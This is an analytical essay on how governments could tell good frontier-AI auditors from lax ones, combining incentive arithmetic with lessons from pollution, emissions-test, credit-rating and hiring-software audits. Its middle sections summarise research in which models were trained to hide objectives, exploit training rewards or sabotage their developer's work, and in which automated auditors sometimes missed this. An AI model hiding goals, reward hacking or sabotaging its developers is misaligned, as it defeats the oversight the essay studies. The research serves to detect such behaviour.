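A government can take its money back from an auditor that missed a danger only if it learns about the miss. In the main model by Bova and colleagues, the government always learns about it. They acknowledge that this would require a government to understand the newest AI systems and to monitor AI companies independently of the auditors. If it can't, a bad auditor may keep its payments because its misses stay hidden.

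### When the government discovers only some misses

The following calculation extends the model and does not appear in the paper by Bova and colleagues. Let *q* be the probability that the government discovers a miss. As before, a good auditor has safe clients and makes 1 less per audit than a bad one, which detects nothing. With a payment of *g*, the good auditor makes *g* − 1. The bad auditor's clients cut corners, and it keeps the payment whenever the government fails to notice, so it makes *g*(1 − *q*) on average. Good auditing is more profitable when *g* − 1 is greater than *g*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to:

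*g* > 1/*q*

The payment must exceed 2 if the government discovers half of all misses, and 10 if it discovers one in ten. The payment of 1.2 in the main example works only if the government discovers more than 83% of misses.

Large payments are an expensive remedy. With a payment of 10, a good auditor would make a profit of 9 on every audit. The government could instead add a fine, *F*, so that a discovered miss costs the auditor *g* + *F*. But the government might also wrongly blame a good auditor. If it does so with probability *f*, the condition becomes:

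(*q* − *f*) × (*g* + *F*) > 1

Suppose that *q* is 0.1 and the government never blames a good auditor. The payment and fine together must exceed 10, so a payment of 1.2 and a fine of 9 would be enough. If the government wrongly blamed good auditors in 5% of audits, the total would have to exceed 20. Mistaken penalties would then cost a good auditor an average of 1 per audit, and it would need a payment of at least 2 to break even. If that error rate rose to 10%, good auditors would be penalised as often as bad ones, and no payment or fine would work. A government that punished the auditor after every disaster would catch more bad auditors, but might gain nothing if it also punished more good ones.

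Delay weakens the incentive further. If an auditor values money due in a year at a sixth less than money today, a penalty due in five years has about 40% of its full effect. If half of misses are discovered, the payment would then have to exceed about 5 instead of 2. Holding the payment back for five years would stop the auditor from spending it, but would not lower the required payment, because a good auditor would also have to wait for its money.

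An auditor can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a bad auditor does four audits a year and its misses take five years to come to light. By then it will have 20 misses. If the government discovers one in ten, the auditor will owe two fines of 9, or 18. If it owns only 5, it will go bankrupt and pay less than a third of what it owes.

The government could revoke the auditor's licence, which works even if the auditor has no savings. But losing a licence is a serious threat only if honest auditing is profitable enough. If the payment is 1.2 per audit and the government discovers one in ten misses, a bad auditor would do ten audits on average before being caught. It would keep the payments for nine of them, a total of 10.8. A good auditor makes 0.2 per audit and would need 54 audits to make as much, which is more than 13 years' work at four a year.

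### Waiting for something to go wrong

The simplest way to discover misses is to monitor accidents and other incidents, which is what Bova and colleagues have in mind. But if the government discovers misses only through disasters, *q* can't be higher than the risk of disaster. With the main example's risk of 0.6, the payment must exceed 1.67. For a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a disaster, it must exceed 100.

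Even with a good reporting system, a government would not discover many of the dangers that auditors miss. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of missed dangers cause visible harm, companies report half of those cases, and investigators trace half of the reports to something the auditor should have found. The government would then discover 5% of misses and need a payment of more than 20. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents, but that improves only the second of these steps.

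The last step, deciding whether an earlier auditor should have foreseen the incident, may be the hardest. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so answering that question would have required a separate investigation. An auditor can also argue that the danger arose after its audit. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, and that a new review follow any serious incident. If the government also kept a copy of the audited model, investigators could check whether the flaw was present at the time of the audit.

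Near misses are more common than disasters, so governments could learn more about auditors from them. Bova and colleagues expect that as disasters become rarer, people will pay more attention to small departures from safety rules, and governments could judge auditors by how well they spot these. They warn that this works only if the methods that find small problems also help to find serious ones. They also ask whether a government would learn that its auditing scheme was failing in time to change it. A government that had only incidents as evidence might well find out too late.

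### Checking the same system again

In a back-check, a second inspector independently examines something an auditor has already examined. Once the auditors have reported, the government can choose at random which audits to repeat, without waiting for harm to occur.

The government's chance of discovering a miss is the share of audits it repeats multiplied by the back-checker's detection rate. The table uses an assumed detection rate of 0.6 and an invented cost of 5 per back-check.

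| Share of audits repeated | Misses discovered | Payment must exceed | Payment plus back-checks, per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 30% | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 12% | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 6% | 16.7 | 17.2 |

With these figures, repeating about half of all audits is cheaper than repeating all of them or only a few. Fines would let the government repeat fewer audits. In an Indian experiment on pollution audits, a package of changes that included repeat checks made auditors more honest, but measuring a chimney's smoke again costs much less than repeating a frontier AI audit.

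The back-checker also has to examine the same system as the first auditor. The company might have updated its model since the first audit, or it could fix the model after learning that a capable inspector was coming. The government could therefore require the company to store an unchanged copy of everything the first auditor examined.

A government that can't judge auditors will also struggle to judge back-checkers, who would probably come from the same few hundred specialists. Paying back-checkers for each problem they found that an auditor had missed would just be another bounty.

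This problem is smaller when a back-checker finds a danger, because other experts can confirm it even if they don't trust the back-checker. If the back-checker finds nothing, the government has a second clean report that may be no more reliable than the first.

### Reading the auditor's files

An inspector can read an auditor's working files, including the tests it ran, the raw results and its notes on anything suspicious. Inspectors check financial auditors this way.

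File inspection can expose a careless auditor even when every company is safe. Incident reports and back-checks reveal nothing about the auditor in that case, but inspectors can still see from its files that it skipped important tests. If inspectors caught careless auditors 20% of the time, a payment of more than 5 would keep auditors careful whether or not their clients needed watching.

An auditor's final report can omit problems that are recorded in the audit files. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's auditing methods on models that the company had trained to sabotage it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of its tests. The notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall summary left it out for two of the three sabotaging models because the evidence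 was buried among many examples of milder bad behaviour. An inspector who read only the summary would have missed the sabotage in those two models.

Files can also mislead. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audit evidence by who could have altered it. The weakest evidence is an AI system's own account of what it did. Logs are better, though the company that keeps them could change them. Records that an outsider has witnessed are better still, because nobody can secretly alter them later. The strongest evidence comes from secure hardware designed to stop anyone from faking records.

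Even an authentic record may cover less than it seems to. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a project that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its program might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the program had stopped reading at exactly its size limit. Nobody had tampered with the records, but anyone who took them for complete copies would have been wrong. Similarly, an AI auditor's log might show that the auditor started a test, but not that the test finished or included the most dangerous cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander want each record to include whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from and what was left out.

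Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body that oversees financial auditors. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the body's standards. They also want AI companies, charities, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of auditors' work. There is no evidence yet on how well either proposal would work for frontier AI. An inspector would also need enough expertise to notice which tests an auditor had left out.

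These methods reveal more misses when combined. Suppose incident reports reveal 5% of misses, back-checks reveal 12% and file inspections reveal 20%. If the methods work independently, together they reveal about 33%. The payment would then have to exceed 3, compared with 5 for file inspections alone.

### What agreement between auditors can show

A government could also give several auditors the same evidence and compare their findings. If only one auditor finds a real danger, the government immediately knows that the others missed it.

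The overlap between two auditors' findings can help estimate how many dangers they both missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one auditor finds 12 dangers and another finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second auditor found half of the first one's dangers, so it probably finds about half of all dangers. Since it found 10, that suggests a total of about 20. Together the auditors found 16, so they missed about 4.

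Comparing two auditors' findings can show how much they missed only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they use the same tools, they may find the same 12 dangers and miss the same 8. Because their findings match, the government could wrongly conclude that they had missed nothing.

There is little evidence on how often human AI auditors agree, but there is some on AI models that act as judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a finding that nine AI judges from seven families of models were worth only about two independent votes. The number of independent auditors that a group is worth can be calculated as:

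*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here, *n* is the number of auditors and *ρ* measures how closely their misses are related, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Nine judges are worth two independent ones when *ρ* is about 0.44. When *ρ* is 0.5, even a thousand auditors are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

Auditors who rely on the same tool can all miss the same dangers, which engineers call "common-cause failure". Suppose every auditor misses 40% of dangers. If their misses are unrelated, two auditors together miss only 16%. But if they all rely on a tool that can't detect 30% of dangers, they will together miss at least 30%, no matter how many auditors there are. Adding one auditor with different tools would therefore help more than adding ten with the same ones.

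Auditors increasingly use AI to read more material than people can manage, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation, so they are likely to share tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a trick that fools one model tends to fool others in the same family, and that models used as judges give higher ratings to text like their own. If most auditors used one company's model to read transcripts, a weakness in that model could affect nearly every audit, including audits of that company.

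Different tools only partly solve the problem, because some dangers are hard for everybody to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

A government should choose back-checkers whose tools and training differ from the first auditor's, and treat disagreements between them as more informative than agreement. It should not reward auditors simply for agreeing, because the one that disagrees may be the only one that found the danger.

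### Testing auditors on planted flaws

The government doesn't know which dangers a real system contains. It can avoid this problem by having someone plant a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

Planting flaws could let the government judge auditors much faster than collecting clean reports. A good auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 has a 1% chance of missing five planted flaws in a row, while an auditor that can't detect anything always misses all five. In the earlier example, the government needed 16 clean reports to be reasonably sure that an auditor was bad.

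Telling a good auditor from a mediocre one takes longer. Suppose the government sets 20 tests and passes any auditor who detects the problem in at least nine. An auditor with a 60% chance of detecting each problem would pass 94% of the time, and one with a 30% chance would pass 11% of the time.

For the best-known test of this kind, described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to hide this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found out.

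Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is also hard. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, AI agents played the same game repeatedly. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model to look for bad behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person still had to review its output.

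In a larger comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They used two training methods to plant the behaviours and two others to teach the models not to confess, and every combination of behaviour and methods gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

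The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58%. Some tools made the agent less successful. One was supposed to make models more honest, but it often led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

Agents also failed to use good tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could ask a model to continue a piece of text, they never did. A government that judges auditors by their equipment could therefore overlook whether they use it.

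The test by Treutlein and colleagues is closer to a real audit. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An Anthropic researcher who plays a similar role in the company's real audits had two hours to identify the saboteurs, using the automated auditor's results. He classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would achieve that about 3% of the time. The automated auditor on its own clearly exposed one of the three saboteurs.

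The result is encouraging, but a company was testing its own method with a single auditor, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Including harmless models was important because an auditor could otherwise pass by calling every model dangerous.

### How a government could use planted flaws

A government could make auditors find planted flaws as a licensing exam. But auditors would know they were being tested, and might work harder than they would on an ordinary audit. To measure effort as well as ability, the government would have to hide the tests among real audits.

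Suppose 10% of audits are secretly tests, and an auditor that fails one loses its payment and pays a fine. An auditor that detects nothing fails every test, so *q* is 0.1. A good auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 fails 40% of them, so *f* is 0.04. The payment and fine together must exceed about 16.7, and the payment alone must be at least 1.67 for a good auditor to break even. Easier tests would be fairer, and if a good auditor found 90% of planted flaws, the total would only have to exceed about 11.1. Like file inspections, these tests would keep auditors alert even if every real client were safe.

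Disguising a test would be difficult because auditors of frontier AI visit the company, interview its staff and know which model they are examining. The company could slip an altered copy of its model in among the genuine ones, and it may be the only organisation able to make a convincing copy. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on records of real work inside Anthropic, which an outsider would not have. But a company that knew where the flaw was could warn an auditor it wanted to keep.

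### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

An auditor who is good at finding planted flaws might still miss real ones. Researchers usually add a flaw by briefly training a finished model on examples of the bad behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes only a small and fairly readable part of the model, while a flaw that developed naturally might be spread more widely.

The training method makes a big difference to the results, even when the hidden behaviours are the same. In the study, the agent succeeded an average of 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, most tools were also worse than ordinary conversation.

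The models in that study did not all show their flaws equally strongly, which could explain some of the difference. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of military matters. They adjusted the methods so that different versions showed each habit about equally often.

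The researchers then tried to detect the habits with four techniques for reading a model's internal workings. Success still varied greatly between versions. The habits were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the data from the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models trained to imitate another model that had them. High scores on the usual kind of planted flaw may therefore overstate how well an auditor would do in practice.

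Planted flaws can also be artificially hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, such as when to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' general abilities. One model, for example, answered yes or no but could not give a reason. After Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, one technique for reading their internal workings improved most on the models that had recovered most of their ordinary abilities. An auditor that failed to find the rule in a damaged model might have found it in a normal one.

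An auditor's score on planted flaws is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of real dangers the auditor would find. Scores are more useful for comparing auditors, provided that the government uses many kinds of flaws and plants them in several ways. Otherwise, the scores might favour auditors whose tools suit one training method. The government would also need to replace the tests regularly so that auditors could not practise on them. Anthropic admits that it used the hidden-objective game both to develop its agent and to test it, which may have made the agent look better than it was.

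An auditor that fails badly on a wide range of planted flaws probably shouldn't audit frontier AI. But passing shows only that an auditor can find the kinds of flaws somebody thought to plant.

### Could companies reveal what they know?

AI companies in the model can see how good their auditors are, so a government might be able to infer an auditor's quality from how its clients behave. Cutting corners makes a company 1.5 times as fast. If one auditor's clients regularly finished their AI models in two thirds of the usual time, the government would have reason to suspect the auditor. But a company can also be fast because it has more computing power or better engineers, so speed could justify a back-check but not a penalty.

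A company's choice of auditor is another clue. A company that changes auditor soon after a critical report may be looking for a lenient one, or it may just want a lower price. Companies would also become more careful about switching once they knew the government was watching.

Asking companies directly is less promising, because a company that is cutting corners wants to protect the auditor that allows it. Its rivals lose the most from careless auditing, but they know less about it and might make false accusations to slow a competitor down. The government could offer a lighter penalty to the first company to admit that its auditor had ignored a danger, as competition authorities do for the first cartel member to confess.

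Current and former employees may be better witnesses, if their contracts allow them to speak. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's contracts once stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed those clauses after the news site Vox exposed them. A government that wanted testimony about auditors would need to make similar clauses unenforceable.

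### Users and journalists as judges

In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users already know which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* adds commentators, such as journalists, who can supply this information by investigating developers or regulators.

A commentator that investigates pays a cost and always gives users the right advice. One that doesn't investigate has to guess. Commentators gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. If users follow their advice, the payoffs imply that investigating is worthwhile when:

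chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

This condition has the same form as the one for auditors and the same weakness, because the penalty works only if people find out that the commentator was wrong. The paper treats the chance of a wrong guess as fixed, but in practice that chance would fall as regulators improved. If 95% of regulators were good, a lazy journalist who praised all of them would be right 95% of the time and would have little reason to investigate.

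Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model journalists who judge developers but do not judge regulators or auditors. Users can pay for a fairly reliable news source or follow a free one that is right only half the time. Safe development collapses if the paid source is too inaccurate or too expensive. For example, if safety costs a developer half of what it gains from a sale and every user follows the paid source, the payoffs imply that the source must be right more than 75% of the time. But once every developer is safe, users can stop paying for the news, and developers can then return to unsafe development.

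Public embarrassment can change companies' behaviour when a failure is obvious, but a superficial audit is much harder to spot. In May 2024 a Google search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to help the cheese stick. Anyone could see that the advice was absurd, and Google improved the feature after widespread ridicule.

It is also unclear how users would respond to information about regulators. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), AI models played users, developers and regulators. In one-round games, letting users see regulators' reputations tended to encourage trust and safe development when GPT-4o played all the parts, but led to low trust when Mistral Large did. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that making trust conditional may sometimes damage cooperation. Because the results depend so heavily on the choice of AI model, they are weak evidence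 about real people.

Journalists and users could judge auditors better if governments published the results of back-checks and planted-flaw tests. Few readers could assess a frontier audit themselves, but anyone can understand that an auditor found only two of 20 planted flaws.

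## What happened in other industries where audit quality was hard to see?

For decades, governments have relied on private auditors to check factories, cars, borrowers and company accounts. In each case, an auditor could please its client by being lenient, and outsiders had trouble detecting this. Most studies of these industries compare companies or periods that differed in many ways. The exception is an experiment on pollution audits in India, where researchers changed the rules for a random half of the factories.

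### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered the most polluting factories to have an annual audit. A private auditor visits the factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its air emissions and wastewater, and reports to the state's pollution board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed new certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor that filed false reports.

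Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audits were unreliable all the same. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800. Some reports sold for as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings. The fees in Gujarat fit Bova and colleagues' assumption that what companies pay does not cover the cost of a good audit.

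The experiment covered 473 factories in the state's two largest cities in 2009 and 2010. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers and the board made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- They paid auditors from a central fund. In the first year, every auditor received about $900 per audit, whatever it reported.
- They sent engineering colleges to back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The colleges arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
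- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The researchers also back-checked some factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, were striking. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit, and the back-checks put the figure at 59%. Many auditors seem to have made up a number slightly below the limit, where it would attract little attention:

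| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| In auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules reduced false reporting by around 80%. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that falsely showed a factory to be within the limit fell from 29% under the old rules to about 5% under the new ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, which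 was still more than chance would easily explain.

Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest audits probably had this uneven effect because factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from the board. It seldom threatened to close them, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases.

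### Which of the changes worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund and the back-checks, because the same factories received all three at once. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one would have done much alone. An auditor could keep a higher fee, or hand part of it back to the client, and still invent the readings. Back-checks would have less effect if a reputation for leniency still brought in customers. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

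The reform improved audits by giving auditors who already knew how to measure pollution a reason to do it, not by bringing better auditors into the scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at factories under the new rules than at those under the old ones.

The first year is a partial test of the flat payment. Every auditor in the scheme received the same fee, and the reports were more honest from the start, even though the researchers had announced no penalty for a bad back-check. But the auditors knew about the back-checks and probably expected the board to drop or strike off anyone it caught, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that flat payments work on their own.

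That threat would have been serious even though the colleges checked only a fifth of the readings. If each factory has a 20% chance of a back-check, a team that invents readings at 15 factories has a 96% chance of facing at least one. A government does not need to check most of what an auditor reports if the auditor can lose all its work over a single bad result.

The evidence for paying auditors by accuracy comes from the scheme's second year. When the new pay began, reported pollution at factories in the scheme rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to factories outside it. The timing suggests that the new pay caused the rise, but every auditor in the scheme switched to it at once, so this part was not an experiment. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed.

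The bonus was also too small to explain the honesty by itself. The researchers estimated that taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about $520 per audit, including travel. The highest fee was only $350 more than the lowest, so an auditor concerned only with that year's income would still have done better by making up the numbers. Auditors were probably also honest because they feared losing future work.

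The accuracy bonus avoided the main fault of a bounty, because an auditor with a clean factory could earn the top rate by reporting that it was clean. But the bonus ranked auditors against each other, so half of them would get the top rate even if all of them were careless. The 34 firms would have found it hard to agree to slack off, but five firms might manage it.

### What Gujarat kept

The researchers roughly estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. The pollution board's leaders approved a permanent version in 2012, and it began in 2015, after the High Court agreed. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee.

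J-PAL presents this as a success, and much of it is. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), by 3ie, which funded the study, reports that the back-checks had still not started four years later. Board officials were reading the audit reports themselves instead. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions. 3ie suspects a shortage of money or staff, or resistance from existing auditors. As 3ie describes it, the plan the board had approved did not include accuracy pay.

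Gujarat therefore kept the parts that separate auditors from their clients and left out the part that would catch a false reading. Nobody has tested that combination, but there are some discouraging signs. CAG, India's national auditor, examined a sample of cases and found that the environmental auditors had measured noise only in the daytime in every case. It also found that the board had not raised the auditors' failings with them.

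India has since extended outside auditing to the whole country. Rules that the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025 call for random assignment and let the government bar auditors that falsify data, but leave the fees to later guidelines. According to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), factories can also hire auditors themselves to check their compliance. Nearly half of the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant that year, so the boards might not have enough staff to act even on honest reports.

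### When customers choose their inspector

In New York State, private garages test whether cars' emissions controls are working. The state fixes the price, at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't win customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and concluded that garages competed by passing cars that should have failed.

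A garage's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. About 7% of cars failed, so this is equivalent to turning one failure in 80 into a pass. The effect is small for a single rival, but some garages had a dozen or more nearby.

This was not an experiment, so pass rates might have been higher in places with many garages because the cars there were cleaner. The researchers allowed for each car's model, age and mileage, and for the neighbourhood. They also looked at garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police force or an electricity company. These garages had no customers to lose, and having rivals nearby did not raise their pass rates, so competition is the most likely explanation for the higher pass rates at other garages.

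Garages had a motive to be lenient because owners were 11% less likely to return the next year to a garage that had failed their car, and a garage could earn far more from repairs than from tests. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to competition with the most leniency. To try to stop cheating, the state carried out nearly 7,000 checks on garages in 2010, some of them undercover. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 that year.

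Gujarat's auditors and New York's garages both worked for a fixed fee. In Gujarat the fee was part of a successful reform, in which factories could not choose their auditor. In New York car owners could choose their garage, and the fixed fee left garages with little to compete on except leniency. A government that paid a fixed sum for AI audits but let companies pick the auditor would give auditors the same incentive to be lenient. This is also a problem for Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets, in which companies choose their private regulator.

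Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem. They judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high ratings to many investments built from bundles of loans, and those investments later lost much of their value.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of why credit ratings go wrong. Griffin and Tang found that, inside one agency, the staff who monitored the investments it rated judged them more accurately than the team that issued the ratings and handled the business side. The gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades, so the agency knew more than its ratings showed. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors, gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

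More competition did not help here either. Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose and became less informative after a third agency entered the market. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge borrowers in advance. This makes it harder for a borrower to pay only for a rating it likes, but the borrower still chooses the agency.

These cases suggest that when companies choose their own auditors, the small number of AI auditors has one advantage, because a dissatisfied company has few others to switch to. Bova and colleagues want many auditors, partly because a large market is harder to corrupt. Their reasoning holds if the government assigns auditors to companies.

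### Is a good reputation enough?

The Gujarat researchers could measure how honest individual auditors were, which is rarely possible. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013) compared 17 auditors working under the old rules. Fifteen reported too little pollution on average, but the shortfall was statistically significant for only seven. The worst were very inaccurate, but a few were honest and still found customers.

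The more accurate auditors seemed to earn more. An auditor a quarter of the way from the top of the ranking charged about 12% more than one a quarter of the way from the bottom, but with only 17 auditors, that difference could be luck. Factories with the better of those two auditors also faced 22% fewer costly penalties, and the evidence for this is somewhat stronger. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner factories hired honest auditors to show the board that they had nothing to hide. The head of the board said the board knew which auditors were good, which also suggests that audit quality is not always as hidden as the model assumes.

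A good reputation kept a few honest auditors in business in a very bad market. This gives some support to Brundage and colleagues, who expect investors and customers to reward AI companies that pass demanding audits. But reputation did not improve the market, because most factories wanted a cheap report that cleared them.

Even a famous auditor of company accounts can fail. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had been building its reputation since 1913. Andersen also earned large consulting fees from Enron. The scandal destroyed Andersen within a year, so its reputation was very valuable, but the risk of losing it had not been enough to make the firm audit Enron properly.

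The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. According to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, the act ended more than 50 years of self-regulation by the auditing profession. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which decides who can audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The board inspects firms with many public clients every year and the rest every three years.

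Congress left the tie between auditor and client mostly in place, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. It limited the other services that an auditor could sell to a company it audited, but it did not make companies change auditors regularly, as three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, had argued it should.

The PCAOB is therefore a test of whether supervising auditors helps when the client still pays. *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* uses the fact that the inspections began to affect different companies at different times. After the inspections began to affect a company, its share price reacted significantly more strongly when profits were higher or lower than expected, apparently because investors took the published figures more seriously.

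This is good evidence that inspections increased trust, but weaker evidence that they made the accounts more accurate, since even an inspector that rarely found anything might have reassured investors. The PCAOB's inspectors could compare an auditor's files with long-established accounting standards, but a similar board for AI would have to begin without such standards.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

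New York City's Local Law 144, which covers AI hiring tools, is one of the few AI audit requirements with a track record. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use software to help select people for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software.

Very few employers published anything at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so it is hard to say how many audits there should have been. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that keeps quiet from one that has no software covered by the law. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem. About three in ten factories in the experiment filed no audit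 report in a given year, and the new rules did not change that.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city's own agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

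For more than two years, the city's low count of violations could have meant that most employers were obeying the law. It took the review, in effect a back-check on the regulator, to show that the regulator had missed most of the violations.

The audits also have problems, even though the law says what the auditor must calculate. For software that gives each applicant a score, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then compares the groups. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this comparison cannot reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, a company with a commercial interest in auditing, but their argument is easy to check.

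Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit shows perfect equality. But if the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open how the auditor gets access to the software, what evidence it should collect and how to interpret the results. An auditor may test the software alone or the whole hiring process around it. If a back-checker disagreed with the auditor, the city could not easily tell whether either had made a mistake.

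### What carries over to frontier AI

In Gujarat, a college could take a reading from the same chimney and get a number that everybody accepted. There is no agreed way to measure the chance that an AI system will deceive its developers or help somebody build a weapon. This matters most for accuracy pay. If a government paid AI auditors for matching a back-checker, it would reward agreement even when both were wrong. Accuracy pay makes more sense where somebody knows the right answer, as in tests with planted flaws.

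Back-checks are also a weaker deterrent when auditors have few clients. A Gujarat team with 15 false reports was almost certain to face a back-check, and the instrument would then show the true pollution level. Suppose an AI auditor does four careless audits a year, each of which misses a danger. If the government repeats 20% of audits and the back-checker finds 60% of dangers, the auditor has only about a 40% chance of being exposed in a given year. A government would have to repeat a larger share of AI audits to deter auditors as strongly.

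A rule that clients may not choose or pay their own auditors is easier to apply to AI, because it does not require anyone to measure danger. A government could assign auditors and pay them from a central fund even if it understood very little about AI. Evidence from pollution audits, car tests and credit ratings supports such a rule, although only the pollution study was an experiment, and it tested the rule together with back-checks.

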